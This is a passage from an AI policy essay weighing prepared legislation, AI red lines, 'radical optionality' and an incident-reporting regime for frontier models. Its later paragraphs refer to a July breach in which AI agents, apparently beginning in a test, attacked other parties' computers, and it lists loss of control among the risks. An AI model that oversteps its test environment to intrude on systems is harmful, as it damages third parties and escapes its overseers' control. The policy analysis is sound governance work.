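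Early drafting also gives other people time to object. Scher and colleagues published their reasons beside each article, so a critic can dispute the 10²⁴ cap without guessing its purpose. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop they held: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That suggests some agreement about which subjects to cover, although people who accept an invitation to a red-lines workshop are likely to favour red lines. It is little evidence of agreement on wording, which was the problem with the sample clause. Specialists in existing treaties may get further with wording. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has begun listing ways people could misuse AI in its field, and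 its inspectors already know what can be checked.

### Objections to preparing texts

A prepared draft may not fit the next incident. British officials had a bill for influenza when a coronavirus arrived, and the Coronavirus Act left out the power to order a lockdown. A draft for AI could be wrong in more ways, because an incident could involve hacking, a weapon, fraud or something nobody has listed. Drafters can partly address this by preparing short, separate clauses for the parts that vary least, such as who investigates, what companies must report and how long an emergency order lasts, which would be useful after most incidents. They can also state which events a clause is not meant for, so that a sponsor who uses it for one of them has to explain why. Neither measure helps if the incident is truly new.

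A second worry is that drafters will exploit fear. People who already want a broad law have a reason to present any incident as proof that it is needed. After a break-in by AI agents, for example, a supporter of the superintelligence treaty could argue for its limits on training and research. The break-in would be relevant to those limits, since more capable agents could do more damage, but it would more directly support much narrower measures. Scher and colleagues openly seek allies with other motives, and write that a halt would also reduce risks such as mass unemployment.

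Supporters of prepared texts usually reply that opportunists will exploit fear whether or not anyone prepares, and that a published draft at least lets people see what its supporters wanted beforehand. This is a good reply only if the draft is public, and even then it doesn't help legislators judge whether the text is really connected to the incident. A sponsor could help them by showing, clause by clause, how the text would have changed what happened.

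Some supporters of red lines fear that planning for a disaster will replace action now. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, waiting leaves less room for effective intervention. Scher and colleagues also argue for acting early, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. This unpredictability is also a problem for the conditional treaty, because safety institutes might recognise the trigger only after it had passed.

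Legislators can introduce a prepared text without waiting for a crisis, as California, New York and Illinois did with their laws on frontier models. But campaigners and legislative staff have limited time, and a group that spends a year perfecting a clause for the next crisis has less time for bills that could pass this session. A text designed for use after a crisis is worthless if the danger is a single irreversible event, but it could be used after an early incident if the danger is a series of smaller ones, as the record of 2026 suggests it may be.

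The remaining objection is that early wording may become difficult to change. Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at LawAI, give the fullest version in their essay *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to change course after choosing an approach. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also cite SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

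The Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure, although it requires yearly updates to its definitions. Fixed limits on training operations also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained at their cap four years from now would match one that needs 81 times as many operations today. This is one reason they would also restrict research.

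Letting an agency update the numbers in a law works, but wording can also become entrenched, as "without authorization" did in American computer-crime law, and the power to change it is harder to delegate. Regulators who could redefine such a phrase would in effect be deciding what is a crime, so the sample clause lets the agency change only deadlines. As a result, the clause's reference to technical barriers could become as awkward as "without authorization" did. The six-year expiry is meant to force a review.

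### Preparing powers and information

Winter and Bullock would have governments prepare differently. Under their "radical optionality", a government avoids heavy regulation for now and builds its ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, and that competent institutions take years to build. Most of their measures concern information and staff:

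- Companies report safety information to the government and publish what isn't sensitive, and auditors later check it.
- The law protects employees who tell officials about serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law.
- Government institutes test advanced models and share the results with allies.
- Agencies pay enough to hire experts, and can call on a reserve of specialists in an emergency.

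They think governments should spend almost without limit on this, since even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. That argument would justify nearly any measure that might do some good, so it doesn't help an official with one bill and twenty staff decide what to do first. Their claim about the burden on companies is easier to check. They say a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

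A red line prohibits something in advance, while radical optionality mostly leaves prohibitions until later. After the Hugging Face breach, a government that had followed radical optionality would have had reports, people who understood them, and investigators. It might have learned about Anthropic's earlier breaches before July. But unless it had also prepared a rule, legislators would still have had to write one in a hurry, though with better information. The two approaches overlap because Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and a prepared prohibition with a trigger is one such commitment.

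They answer several objections to their own plan. One is that a regulator with more capacity might use it too eagerly. They reply that elected officials must supervise the regulator and that reports and evaluations are hard to abuse. Because of the risk of government abuse, they leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they accept that in a real emergency the executive might need to do similar things quickly. The emergency power in paragraph 5 of the sample clause carries the same risk on a smaller scale, so the order expires after 14 days unless a court extends it.

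Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes stronger rules. Before releasing a powerful system to the public, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. In it, the company might claim that the system can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Any event that weakens one of these claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the system, and require all relevant companies to improve their safety measures. Ortega models this on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous microbes, where regulators also learn from near misses.

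The definition is clever because nobody has to predict the incident. Companies state what they believe to be safe, and any surprise counts against those claims. But companies write the claims themselves, and a vague claim is hard to weaken, so the agency would have to reject vague ones. It could do that only with the kind of experts Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.

Ortega limits the scheme to systems that companies have released to the public, though he notes that national security cases could in principle cover internal use. OpenAI had released only one of the two models behind the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the case for that model had claimed that it couldn't carry out such an attack, the breach would have weakened that claim, and OpenAI would arguably have had to report it even though the attack began in a test. The unreleased model would have had no case to weaken. The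 sample clause covers both models because it applies to what an agent does to someone else's computer, whether or not the model is for sale. It wouldn't cover a dangerous ability that appeared in a sealed test and harmed nobody, but an incident regime extended to internal use could catch that.
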